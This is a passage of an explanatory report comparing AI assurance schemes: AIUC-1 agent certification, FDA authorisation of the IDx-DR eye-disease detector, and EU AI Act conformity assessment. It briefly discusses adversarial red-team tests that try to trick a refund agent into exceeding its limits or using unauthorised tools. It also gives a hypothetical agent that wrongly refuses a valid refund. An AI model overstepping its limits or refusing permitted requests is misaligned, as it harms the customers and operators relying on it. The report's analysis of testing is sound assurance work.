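
AIUC-1 addresses that question more directly. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a start-up that emerged in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). AIUC-1 covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The release of 15 July 2026 contains 51 current requirements, each made up of one or more controls, the specific measures an auditor looks for. AIUC sent this release with its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear says there are 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, depending on what the agent does. Limebear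 works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate.

AIUC lists the controls as "shoulds" and "mays", and marks the mandatory ones in a separate online registry. Readers used to ISO's "shall" could therefore mistake some of AIUC's obligations for advice.

The requirements call for quite different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Examples from the July 2026 release |
|---|---|
| Tests by outsiders at least every three months | Adversarial attacks, harmful or out-of-scope outputs, hallucinations, unauthorised use of tools |
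| The vendor's own tests | Tests before the vendor deploys a significant change |
| Working safeguards | Caps on transactions, limits on data access, logs of the agent's activity |
| Documents | Data policies, plans for handling failures, a record of where data processing takes place |
| The model developer's test results | Help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |

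A vendor that licenses its language model can meet the two requirements on harm to society (last row) with results from the model's developer. That is sensible, since a seller of office software is unlikely to have weapons experts. But it means that part of a third-party certificate for an agent can rest on the developer's own tests of its model.

The standard covers the qualifications of the outside assessors, how often they test and what records to keep. It does not say how many failed tests would make an agent fail overall. According to Limebear, the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk, and AIUC advises banks to record "acceptance criteria" next to test results. An individual audit report may therefore contain a pass mark, but a buyer cannot learn it from the standard alone.

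The closest thing to a number is in the requirement on accountability for changes, where AIUC gives a 10% change in performance on evaluations as an example of a change that needs formal approval. A drop in an agent's accuracy from 95% to 87% would be smaller than that, although wrong decisions would have risen from 5% to 13%.

AIUC illustrates its standard with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor would show that the agent can use only approved tools, that it has transaction limits, and that the system records each use of a tool. An outside tester would then try to make the agent break those limits. This would be a good way to find out whether a shopper can talk the customer-service agent, which has a $200 refund limit, into paying $2,000.

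AIUC-1 certification would be a poor way to find out whether the agent decides ordinary cases correctly. An agent that refused a valid $40 refund would not have used an unauthorised tool or exceeded a limit, so tests for those failures would miss the error. The hallucination tests might catch it if the agent invented a returns policy, but perhaps not if it misread a delivery date. AIUC-1 has no general requirement for an outsider to measure how often the agent does its normal job properly.

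### Who tests, who audits and who decides

AIUC carries out the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the report, according to both Schellman (2026) and AIUC. UiPath's press release is therefore only partly right to describe the certification as "conducted by Schellman". BSI, a British certification body, similarly offers only the audit of policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

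So Schellman can issue the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate itself, but for AIUC-1, the company that wrote the standard and ran the tests decides whether to certify.

AIUC also chooses the auditors. It calls them "accredited" in its documents, and Schellman uses both "accredited" and "authorized" in its announcement. "Authorized" is more accurate in ISO/IEC's terms, because an accreditation body judges a certifier as an independent third party, whereas AIUC depends on its auditors to bring in and process applications for its own certificate. Schellman's accreditation from ANAB and the three accreditations that BSI advertises are for ISO/IEC 42001 and don't carry over to AIUC-1. AIUC may still choose its auditors carefully, and it has good reason to drop a bad one.

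Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, makes the related point in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that calling AIUC-1 a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority. He adds that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to put forward. The vendor also chooses its auditor, which raises the same problem of repeat business as in Illinois. ISO/IEC 42001 audits have that problem too, but an accreditation body can intervene in them.

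AIUC also helps clients prepare for its own tests, which an accredited certifier would find difficult. In the usual process, according to Schellman, AIUC first helps the client fix gaps in its policies and technical safeguards, then tests the result. Schellman says that it only assesses and does not advise. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, bars them from providing consultancy to their clients, for much the same reason as ISO/IEC 17021-1 does. AIUC's help probably makes agents safer, but it also means that AIUC judges safeguards it helped to design.

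UiPath was a "Founding Technical Contributor" to AIUC-1, so it helped shape the requirements it later met. Companies also help write ISO standards, and people who build agents know a lot about how agents fail. Still, a buyer should be cautious about treating AIUC-1 as a standard that outsiders set for UiPath.

### Insurance as an incentive and a conflict

AIUC also sells insurance against harm done by AI agents. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". This is a good argument, because if AIUC certifies an unreliable agent and then insures it, claims will follow, so AIUC has a reason to test properly. An auditor with no financial stake may lose some reputation when a certified product fails, but seldom has to pay for the damage. There is also a precedent in UL, the laboratory that tests electrical appliances, which grew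 out of the insurance industry.

Zeltser sees a conflict of interest in the same arrangement, because AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Whenever AIUC refuses a certificate, it loses a certificate holder and perhaps an insurance customer. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

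How far the incentive offsets the conflict depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and that a partner company pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission and possibly extra payments when claims are low. (Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it has its own interest in how people view certification.) If a policy cost $100,000 a year and AIUC's commission were 20%, AIUC would earn $20,000 a year. If the agent then caused a $1 million loss, the partner would pay the claim, and AIUC might lose a bonus and, after enough bad years, the partner. That gives AIUC an incentive, but a much weaker one than if it had to pay the $1 million itself.

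It also works only for insured agents and insured losses. ElevenLabs bought a policy when it was certified, but UiPath's announcement does not mention one. And a shopper who is wrongly refused $40 will rarely make an insurance claim, so thousands of these mistakes might never reach the insurer. The insurance business gives AIUC a reason to look for rare, expensive failures but little reason to look for small, frequent ones, which the retailer would have to measure itself.

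AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board. It also warned that relying on a small number of assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence", which would happen if AIUC's own tests missed a kind of failure. To address its commercial interest, AIUC could seek accreditation as a product certifier under ISO/IEC 17065, so that an outsider could check how it keeps insurance sales separate from certification decisions.

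### What 2,000 scenarios can show

UiPath reports that evaluators tested its products in more than 2,000 "enterprise risk scenarios", but it does not report how many the products failed. Even if they failed none, the tests would not prove that UiPath's agents almost never fail.

The best case is a random sample. Imagine that a tester draws 2,000 tasks at random from an agent's real work, and the agent handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

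- (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%

The upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks. The true rate could be zero, but the test cannot rule out rates up to about 0.15%. A retailer with 10,000 refund requests a month could therefore get up to 15 wrong decisions a month from an agent with a perfect test record. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

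UiPath's scenarios were also spread over three products. If each product had an equal share, about 667 scenarios, the bound for each would be 0.45%, or 4,500 failures in a million tasks.

Adversarial scenarios do not support even these figures, because nobody draws them at random from an agent's work. Testers write them to make the agent fail, often starting from real incidents. The failure rate in such a test can therefore be much higher or much lower than the rate in normal use. Take two invented refund agents, each of which receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks:

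| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on attacks | 5% | 0% |
| Failure rate on ordinary requests | 0.1% | 3% |
| Expected failures in 2,000 adversarial scenarios | 100 | 0 |
| Expected failures in a million real requests | 1,049 | 29,970 |

Agent D has a perfect score on the adversarial test but makes almost 29 times as many mistakes in use as agent C. The retailer might still prefer agent D, because one successful attack can cost more than hundreds of wrong refunds, and an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again. The number of attacks could therefore rise above 1,000. If agent C became known as an easy target, its failures could increase quickly without any change to the agent.

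Another reason the number of scenarios is a weak guide is that AIUC-1's library of more than 5,000 includes many versions of the same kinds of attack, as Mindgard explains. An agent that resists one version will often resist the others, so a buyer learns less from 2,000 related scenarios than from 2,000 independent ones. The 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories that ElevenLabs reports don't show that its agents are safer or better tested than UiPath's, because a voice agent and a program that reads documents face different attacks.

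If a vendor fixes every failure and the tester then repeats the same scenarios, a final score of zero failures shows that the known problems are fixed. But it overstates how well the agent would do against new attacks, just as a benchmark score overstates performance on new questions when an evaluator has tuned the prompt on the test questions.

Adversarial tests are still useful because a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the vendor can fix it before a criminal finds it. A random sample of 2,000 tasks would almost certainly miss a dangerous request that comes up once in a million. The retailer needs both adversarial tests and random samples. AIUC-1 already requires vendors to keep logs of their agents' activity where permitted, so a vendor could have an outsider draw 2,000 real tasks from the logs at random and grade them. This would provide an estimate of the failure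 rate, which adversarial tests cannot provide.

### Retests and changes

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, so UiPath's should run until about March 2027. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor reviews the other controls once a year. For software that changes often, quarterly testing is a clear improvement on an annual visit. AIUC also updates the tests. Its January 2026 revision, for example, added controls for voice agents.

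An agent can change in the three months between outside tests, though. AIUC advises banks to reassess an agent after a change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions, among other things. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to approve important changes and test them before deployment, but the vendor runs those tests itself. An agent could therefore run on a new model for weeks before the next outside test.

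Mindgard found no published procedure for failed retests and no stated grace period, so it is also unclear whether a vendor would lose its certificate at once or keep it for months while it works on a fix. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest.

### Reading the two certificates

A buyer should look for different things on each certificate, and will have to ask the vendor for some of them.

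| What to read | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Scope statement: which parts of the company and which activities | Products tested, with versions, tools and data flows |
| Requirements | Edition of the standard, and the statement of applicability | Release of the standard, and which optional controls the vendor chose |
| Issuer | The certification body | AIUC, with the auditor named separately |
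| Check on the issuer | An accreditation body's mark, valid for ISO/IEC 42001 | None from an outside accreditation body |
| Dates | Three-year validity; date of the last surveillance audit | One-year validity; date of the last quarterly test |
| Results | Nonconformities and what the company did about them | Failures in each category, the pass mark, and repairs |

UiPath's announcement gives the names, but not the version numbers, of the three products that evaluators tested for AIUC-1: Intelligent Extraction Processing (IXP), Agents and Autopilot. A buyer can look for a certificate in the public STAR Registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that companies listed there could add AIUC-1. Listing is voluntary, so a company may have a certificate that does not appear in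 the registry.

The retailer should then compare what was certified with what it plans to run. Suppose it builds its own refund agent on UiPath's platform, with its own instructions, returns policy and payment tool. UiPath's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how UiPath manages AI, and the AIUC-1 certificate covers UiPath's products as the evaluators tested them, so neither covers the retailer's agent. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

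Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, dealt with this gap by separately certifying the voice agent it built on ElevenLabs' certified platform. According to Limebear, customers who do this start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. The remaining requirements include those for the parts that depend on the customer's own agent, where most of a retailer's wrong refunds would come from.

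## An eye-disease detector authorised against a pass mark set in advance

UiPath published the number of scenarios its agents faced, but not how many they failed or what counted as a pass. Both are public for IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage from diabetes that is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. On 11 April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR for sale. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician also reading the image. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics, and the product is called LumineticsCore.

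IDx-DR is for primary care clinics, because fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. A staff member takes two photographs of each retina. If the photographs are good enough, the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*.

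### Permission to sell a product

FDA's authorisation is the government's permission to market a medical device for a stated use. Selling a device without the required permission is illegal, whereas a vendor can often do without a certificate. (In the European Union, notified bodies assess most medical software, as the next section explains.) The authorisation also has no expiry date, so the controls on later changes matter more than they would for a 12-month certificate.

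FDA had to weigh the benefits of IDx's detector against its risks before authorising it, so passing a trial was not enough. *IDx-DR*, a copy of the agency's decision summary from the consultancy Innolitics, gives the reasoning. The main risk was a false negative, which could delay treatment. But the disease progresses slowly, so clinicians would have another chance to find a missed case at a later screening. FDA concluded that the probable benefits, including saved eyesight, outweighed the risks.

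IDx used the "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. A successful application creates a category with rules that later products of the same kind must meet. The rules for retinal diagnostic software require makers to report its accuracy with confidence intervals, test it under the expected conditions of use, train its users and write a protocol for changes. They do not set a minimum accuracy, so the pass mark described below applied only to IDx's trial, and another maker could agree a different one with the FDA.

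### The trial in ten clinics

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites between January and July 2017. The staff who operated the system had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training.

A professional photographer then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of each participant's retinas and scanned the centre of each retina. Three experts at the independent Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs without seeing the software's results, and their majority view became the reference answer. The software was meant to detect "more than mild" disease, which the researchers defined by a level on a standard severity scale or by swelling in the centre of the retina.

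IDx paid for the trial, and some of the authors were affiliated with the company. To limit its influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial, held the results and denied IDx access to both until the data were final. IDx therefore could not adjust the software after seeing its first mistakes.

The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants:

| Software's result | Disease according to the experts | No such disease according to the experts |
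|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, here 173 ÷ 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears, here 556 ÷ 621, or 89.5%. The official results, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for a planned change in recruitment. Partway through, the researchers sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases of the disease.

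Most of the 25 missed cases were less urgent. By the photographic standard, 38 participants had disease that threatened their sight, and the software flagged 37 of them.

Of the 81 participants left out of the analysis, eight had not completed the procedures, 40 had no complete grading from the experts, and 33 had photographs that the software rejected. (In places, FDA's summary gives 35 and 38 for the last two groups.) Ten of the 33 had the disease. Sensitivity falls to 83% (173 of 208) if these ten count as missed, and rises to 88% (183 of 208) if they count as found because, under the instructions, clinics should retest or refer such patients.

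An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop. In the laboratory study, the experts had graded the same images as the software, whereas in the trial they had better photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Clinic staff also took worse photographs than professionals, and the trial recruited patients as they came instead of using a selected set. A clinic relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 cases in 100, compared with about 13 based on the trial.

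The trial's figures also depend on who takes the test. About 24% of the participants analysed had the disease, and 73% of the positive results were correct. If another clinic tested 1,000 patients, of whom 100 had the disease, the software would correctly flag about 87 patients and wrongly flag about 84, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. Only about half of its positive results would then be correct.

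### How an 85% goal fits with a lower bound of 81.8%

The researchers had goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and IDx-DR exceeded both. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be below 85%. IDx-DR still passed because the statistical test used a threshold below 85%.

The pass marks were set in the trial's null hypotheses, the claims it tried to rule out. These were that the true sensitivity was below 75% and that the true specificity was below 77.5%. To succeed, the trial had to rule out both, with a 2.5% risk of error for each. The lower ends of the two confidence intervals therefore had to be above 75% and 77.5%, and they were 81.8% and 88.3%.

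The researchers used the 85% goal as the alternative hypothesis when planning the size of the trial. They calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease. If the true sensitivity was 85%, a trial of that size would have about an 85% chance of ruling out a sensitivity of 75%. FDA's summary also calls 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds", which suggests a second check, comparing the measured rates with the goals.

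The choice of rule makes a large difference. With 198 cases of the disease, Wilson's formula gives roughly these pass marks:

| Rule for sensitivity | Cases the software had to find | Result with 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval above 75% | 161 | Pass |
| Measured rate above 85% | 169 | Pass |
| Lower end of the interval above 85% | 179 | Fail |

The claim that IDx-DR "exceeded 85%" is therefore true of the measured sensitivity, but the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 85%. For specificity, even the lower end of the interval was above the 82.5% goal, so the distinction doesn't matter.

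The missing gradings could have brought sensitivity below 85%. When the researchers assumed that the experts would have contradicted the software on all 40 participants without a grading, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. That interval still rules out 75%, but all of it is below 85%.

FDA's decision was still reasonable. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same severity standard. The comparison is rough because the patients differed between studies, but software with a true sensitivity of 82% would probably find many cases that such examinations miss. It would also reach people who were not having eye examinations.

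### Why FDA could make a yes-or-no decision

FDA had five things that are hard to obtain for a general-purpose assistant, such as a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

| | IDx-DR | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | One disease, in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis, using one model of camera | Almost any request |
| Reference answer | The majority view of three expert readers | Clear for some requests; for others, experts disagree or many answers are acceptable |
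| Pass mark | Discussed with FDA before the trial | None that would suit every use |
| Intended users | Clinic staff with four hours' training | Anyone, usually without training |
| Later changes | A protocol for when the maker must return to FDA | The developer may replace the model at any time |

The narrow use matters most because it makes the others possible. Experts could agree on a reference answer because they had only one question to settle. The software could give only two results, so its consistency was also easy to check. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and for 23 of them the software gave the same result on every usable set of photographs. A chatbot can word the same advice in many ways, so someone must decide which differences matter before checking its consistency.

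The software's narrow use also limits what a negative result means. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them received a negative result. These results weren't errors, because IDx-DR is not designed to detect glaucoma and its label includes a warning about this. But a patient could easily take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

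The retailer's refund agent is closer to IDx-DR than to a general-purpose assistant. The retailer could set a pass mark, freeze the agent's version until the test is over, and have three experienced employees decide 500 past requests without seeing the agent's decisions. Long conversations would be harder to test this way, because what a shopper writes next depends on the agent's last answer.

### Agreeing changes in advance

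IDx's 2018 protocol described which changes to the software could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Before selling a version with such a change, the company had to file a new 510(k), a submission to show that the version was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. FDA issued decisions on further submissions for the product in June 2021, according to Innolitics, and in June 2022. The trial had used version 2.0, and the 2022 submission covered version 2.3.

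A predetermined change control plan reduces the need for such submissions. The maker describes future changes in its application, and FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without asking FDA again. FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

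FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance on these plans for AI software. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, writes that a plan should contain the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, write that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

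Suppose the maker of an eye-disease detector plans to retrain it for a second camera. Its plan could require a test on photographs of 1,000 new patients, graded by independent experts, and allow the release only if the lower ends of both intervals are above 80%. If either lower end is 78%, the maker cannot release the new version under the plan. Adding glaucoma would require a new submission because it changes the intended use.

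This gives a practical answer to how much an AI system can change before its old assessment stops applying, a question ISO/IEC's drafters left open. It works only for changes the maker can foresee. The maker also usually runs the tests itself, as vendors do between AIUC-1's quarterly retests, but FDA has reviewed the method and the pass mark beforehand.

### Performance after authorisation

The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed the detector, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, which gives it a stronger reason to catch errors than AIUC's insurance commission gives AIUC.

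However, routine use doesn't reveal the detector's sensitivity. A clinic can count unusable photographs and learn from eye specialists how many referred patients had the disease. But patients with negative results don't normally get an expert grading, so missed cases aren't found until a later examination. To measure sensitivity in practice, researchers would also have to send experts a random sample of the negative cases. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* used real-world data from different types of practice to study what helps clinics adopt the detector. Adoption gets more people tested, but it isn't evidence that the software still finds 87% of cases.

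A new version of a detector may need a new trial. Digital Diagnostics developed LumineticsGo for a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one photograph of each eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view, so the 2017 results could not simply carry over to it. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study of this version at eight primary care sites from March to November 2023, again with FDA's input on the goals. The researchers registered their hypotheses publicly on 29 March, 26 days after enrolment began. Registering them before enrolment would have been better, but even this date limits how far anyone could change the goals to suit the results.

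*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trials of a rival detector, AEYE-DS. Three prospective studies of more than 1,200 patients compared the detector with experts at a reading centre. Several of the authors work for its maker, AEYE Health, so it again matters that the reference was independent.

### Thinner evidence for other AI devices

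By September 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. Many had no trial like IDx-DR's. Medical Device Network reports that makers of AI devices sold in the United States have often relied mainly on retrospective tests, which use data collected in the past, or on fixed benchmarks. IDx-DR's drop from 97% in the laboratory to 87% in clinics shows that such tests can overstate how well a device will perform in clinics.

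Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that standards for monitoring products after they go on sale are "still looser than they should be". Owens thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but said from experience that this does not always happen.

FDA accepts part of the criticism. In autumn 2025, it asked for public comments on real-world performance, including how to detect and correct a decline. It said that retrospective tests and benchmarks help establish a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. But FDA does not think every product needs a trial on new patients. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, it suggests matching the evidence to the product's use and risk, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical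 Devices* (2026).

That is a sensible position for software that measures an organ on a scan before a radiologist checks the measurement. It would be much harder to defend for software like IDx-DR, whose result no clinician checks at the time. A hospital cannot tell from the word "authorised" which kind of evidence a product has, so it needs to read the decision summary.

### Medical products built on language models

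As of September 2026, FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. A government spokesperson confirmed this to MedTech Dive. UpDoc, which Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* mentions, is a borderline case. FDA cleared it in 2025, and its voice agent talks to patients but plays only a limited role. Other products fall outside the device rules. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature for wellness advice in 2024 and said it did not need FDA review.

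Some generative products have reached patients through a pilot called TEMPO, in which FDA can agree not to enforce the requirement for authorisation while a manufacturer collects and shares data from real use. Patients therefore use the product before FDA has decided whether it works, the reverse of the order for IDx-DR. Limbic, one of the four participants, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone from an AI voice agent. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that FDA plans to admit up to 40 participants.

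FDA published the discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. It contains questions for the public and does not change any policy. FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. Benchmark tests would first measure a product's medical knowledge, analysis, communication and safety. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the product alongside normal care without letting it affect patients. Independent third parties might run some of the tests or look after the test data. FDA would expect an evaluation of the finished product, not just of the language model inside it.

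The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical examination is useful partly because people who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones. This may not be true of language models, since NIST found that human ratings of difficulty were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. Testing a product alongside normal care would catch some unexpected failures on easy tasks, provided that enough patients use it.

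The intended use is also harder to define. Arnold & Porter explain that a chatbot may begin by giving general information and become more directive as the conversation continues. A patient who asks what causes headaches might, ten messages later, be relying on the chatbot's advice to decide whether to go to hospital. FDA is considering whether products for patients carry more risk than those for professionals, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer.

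FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. A test of 300 conversations would have about a 74% chance of finding no dangerous advice. Once the chatbot is on sale, experts could review a random sample of 3,000 real conversations, with a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous case. But if patients had 100,000 conversations a month, about 100 conversations would contain dangerous advice every month until somebody fixed the problem. Accepting more uncertainty before sale is therefore much easier to justify for low-risk advice than for decisions about emergencies.

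A maker may not control when its product changes. IDx could lock its software for the trial, but a company that rents a language model may find that the supplier has updated it. FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give FDA confidential files about their models, which device makers could then cite in their applications. These files would help FDA understand the model, but the device maker would still have to retest its product after an update.

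The discussion paper leaves the pass mark largely open. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that FDA does not discuss how makers should set the requirements from which they derive acceptance criteria, and argues that this question should come before the choice of tests. Lenz also doubts that FDA will accept more uncertainty before sale, since it has suggested similar trade-offs for other devices but been reluctant to make them.

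One way to set a pass mark would be to divide the product's work into narrower tasks. For a symptom chatbot, doctors could write 200 cases that need emergency care and 200 that do not. The maker and the FDA could agree beforehand that the chatbot must send at least 195 of the emergencies to hospital and no more than 20 of the others. This would test one important decision, much as IDx-DR's trial did, but the chatbot's other advice would need separate tests.

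## The EU AI Act: when a CE marking involves an outsider and when it does not

The FDA reviewed the evidence on IDx-DR before anyone could sell it. The European Union has no agency that does this for AI systems. Under its 2024 AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have the system assessed, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking, which also appears on toys, lifts and medical devices. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider does the whole assessment itself. For some systems, the assessment also involves a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

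The letters "CE" look the same whether or not an outside body assessed the system. Article 48, in the copy of the Act at ETO Agora, an online collection of AI laws, requires a notified body's identification number to follow the letters if that body was responsible for the assessment. On a stand-alone AI system, a "CE" without a number therefore generally means that the provider assessed its own product.

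In two invented examples, a retailer buys a tool that reads and ranks job applicants' CVs, and a football stadium buys cameras and software that compare visitors' faces with photographs of banned fans. The stadium's system performs remote biometric identification. This means recognising people by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement.

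### The position in December 2026

Neither provider needs a CE marking under the AI Act yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a week before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include both invented systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Legislators said they postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late.

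Some systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If the CV tool's provider first sells it in November 2027, the Act's high-risk duties will apply only if the provider later changes the design significantly. One unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. The retailer could therefore legally buy the tool in 2029 without anyone having assessed it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

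This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline. Software that changes often will probably lose the exemption sooner than a product with a fixed design. Still, a missing CE marking in 2028 will not prove that the provider broke the law, so a buyer should ask when the provider first sold the system.

### The requirements

The CV tool and the stadium's system have to meet the same requirements, in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act:

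| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test the system before sale |
| 10 | Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the system, its development and its tests in enough detail for an assessor to judge compliance |
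| 12 | Records | Make the system log events automatically |
| 13 | Instructions | Tell the organisation using the system about its accuracy, limits and risks |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system |
| 15 | Performance | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

The testing rule in Article 9 goes further than NIST's guidance or New York City's law because it requires a pass mark. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's intended purpose, but the Act does not specify what those thresholds should be.

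A provider could therefore choose a lenient threshold, as developers in Illinois can in their own safety frameworks. Unlike in Illinois, however, a European authority can challenge the threshold itself as inappropriate.

For the stadium, a threshold that sounds strict may still be too loose. Suppose 50,000 people attend a match, including 20 banned fans, and the system recognises 90% of those fans. The table shows how the results vary with the share of other visitors it wrongly matches.

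| Visitors wrongly matched | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 18 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 18 | 78% |

At 0.1%, guards would stop almost three innocent people for every banned fan. The Act reduces this danger for remote biometric identification in another way. Under Article 14, the stadium may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police and border uses are exempt. The check helps only if both people look carefully and don't just trust the software.

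The technical documentation is the main evidence in every assessment. It includes the test procedures, the metrics, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must keep it available to the authorities for ten years, but it is not public. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns the requirements into questions for providers. A provider can easily answer those about whether something exists, such as a risk management system or the technical documentation. Deciding whether it used "high-quality datasets" or whether the system's accuracy is appropriate takes judgement, and an outsider's opinion would be most useful on questions like these.

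### The CV tool: the provider assesses itself

The first of Annex III's eight points covers biometrics, and the other seven cover areas such as education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates falls under employment. A provider can avoid the high-risk label if its system does only a minor task and does not materially influence decisions. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, such as a tool that ranks applicants by their CVs.

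For points 2 to 8, the provider must use a procedure called internal control, which does not involve a notified body. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* gives the provider three things to verify:

- its quality management system meets Article 17, which covers matters such as testing, data management and handling of incidents
- the technical documentation shows that the system meets the requirements
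- the design process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation

The provider then signs a declaration taking responsibility for the system's compliance and affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software. It also registers the tool in a public EU database. In ISO/IEC's terms, the provider's declaration is a first-party declaration. A provider is wrong to call its CV tool "CE certified", because no third party has certified it.

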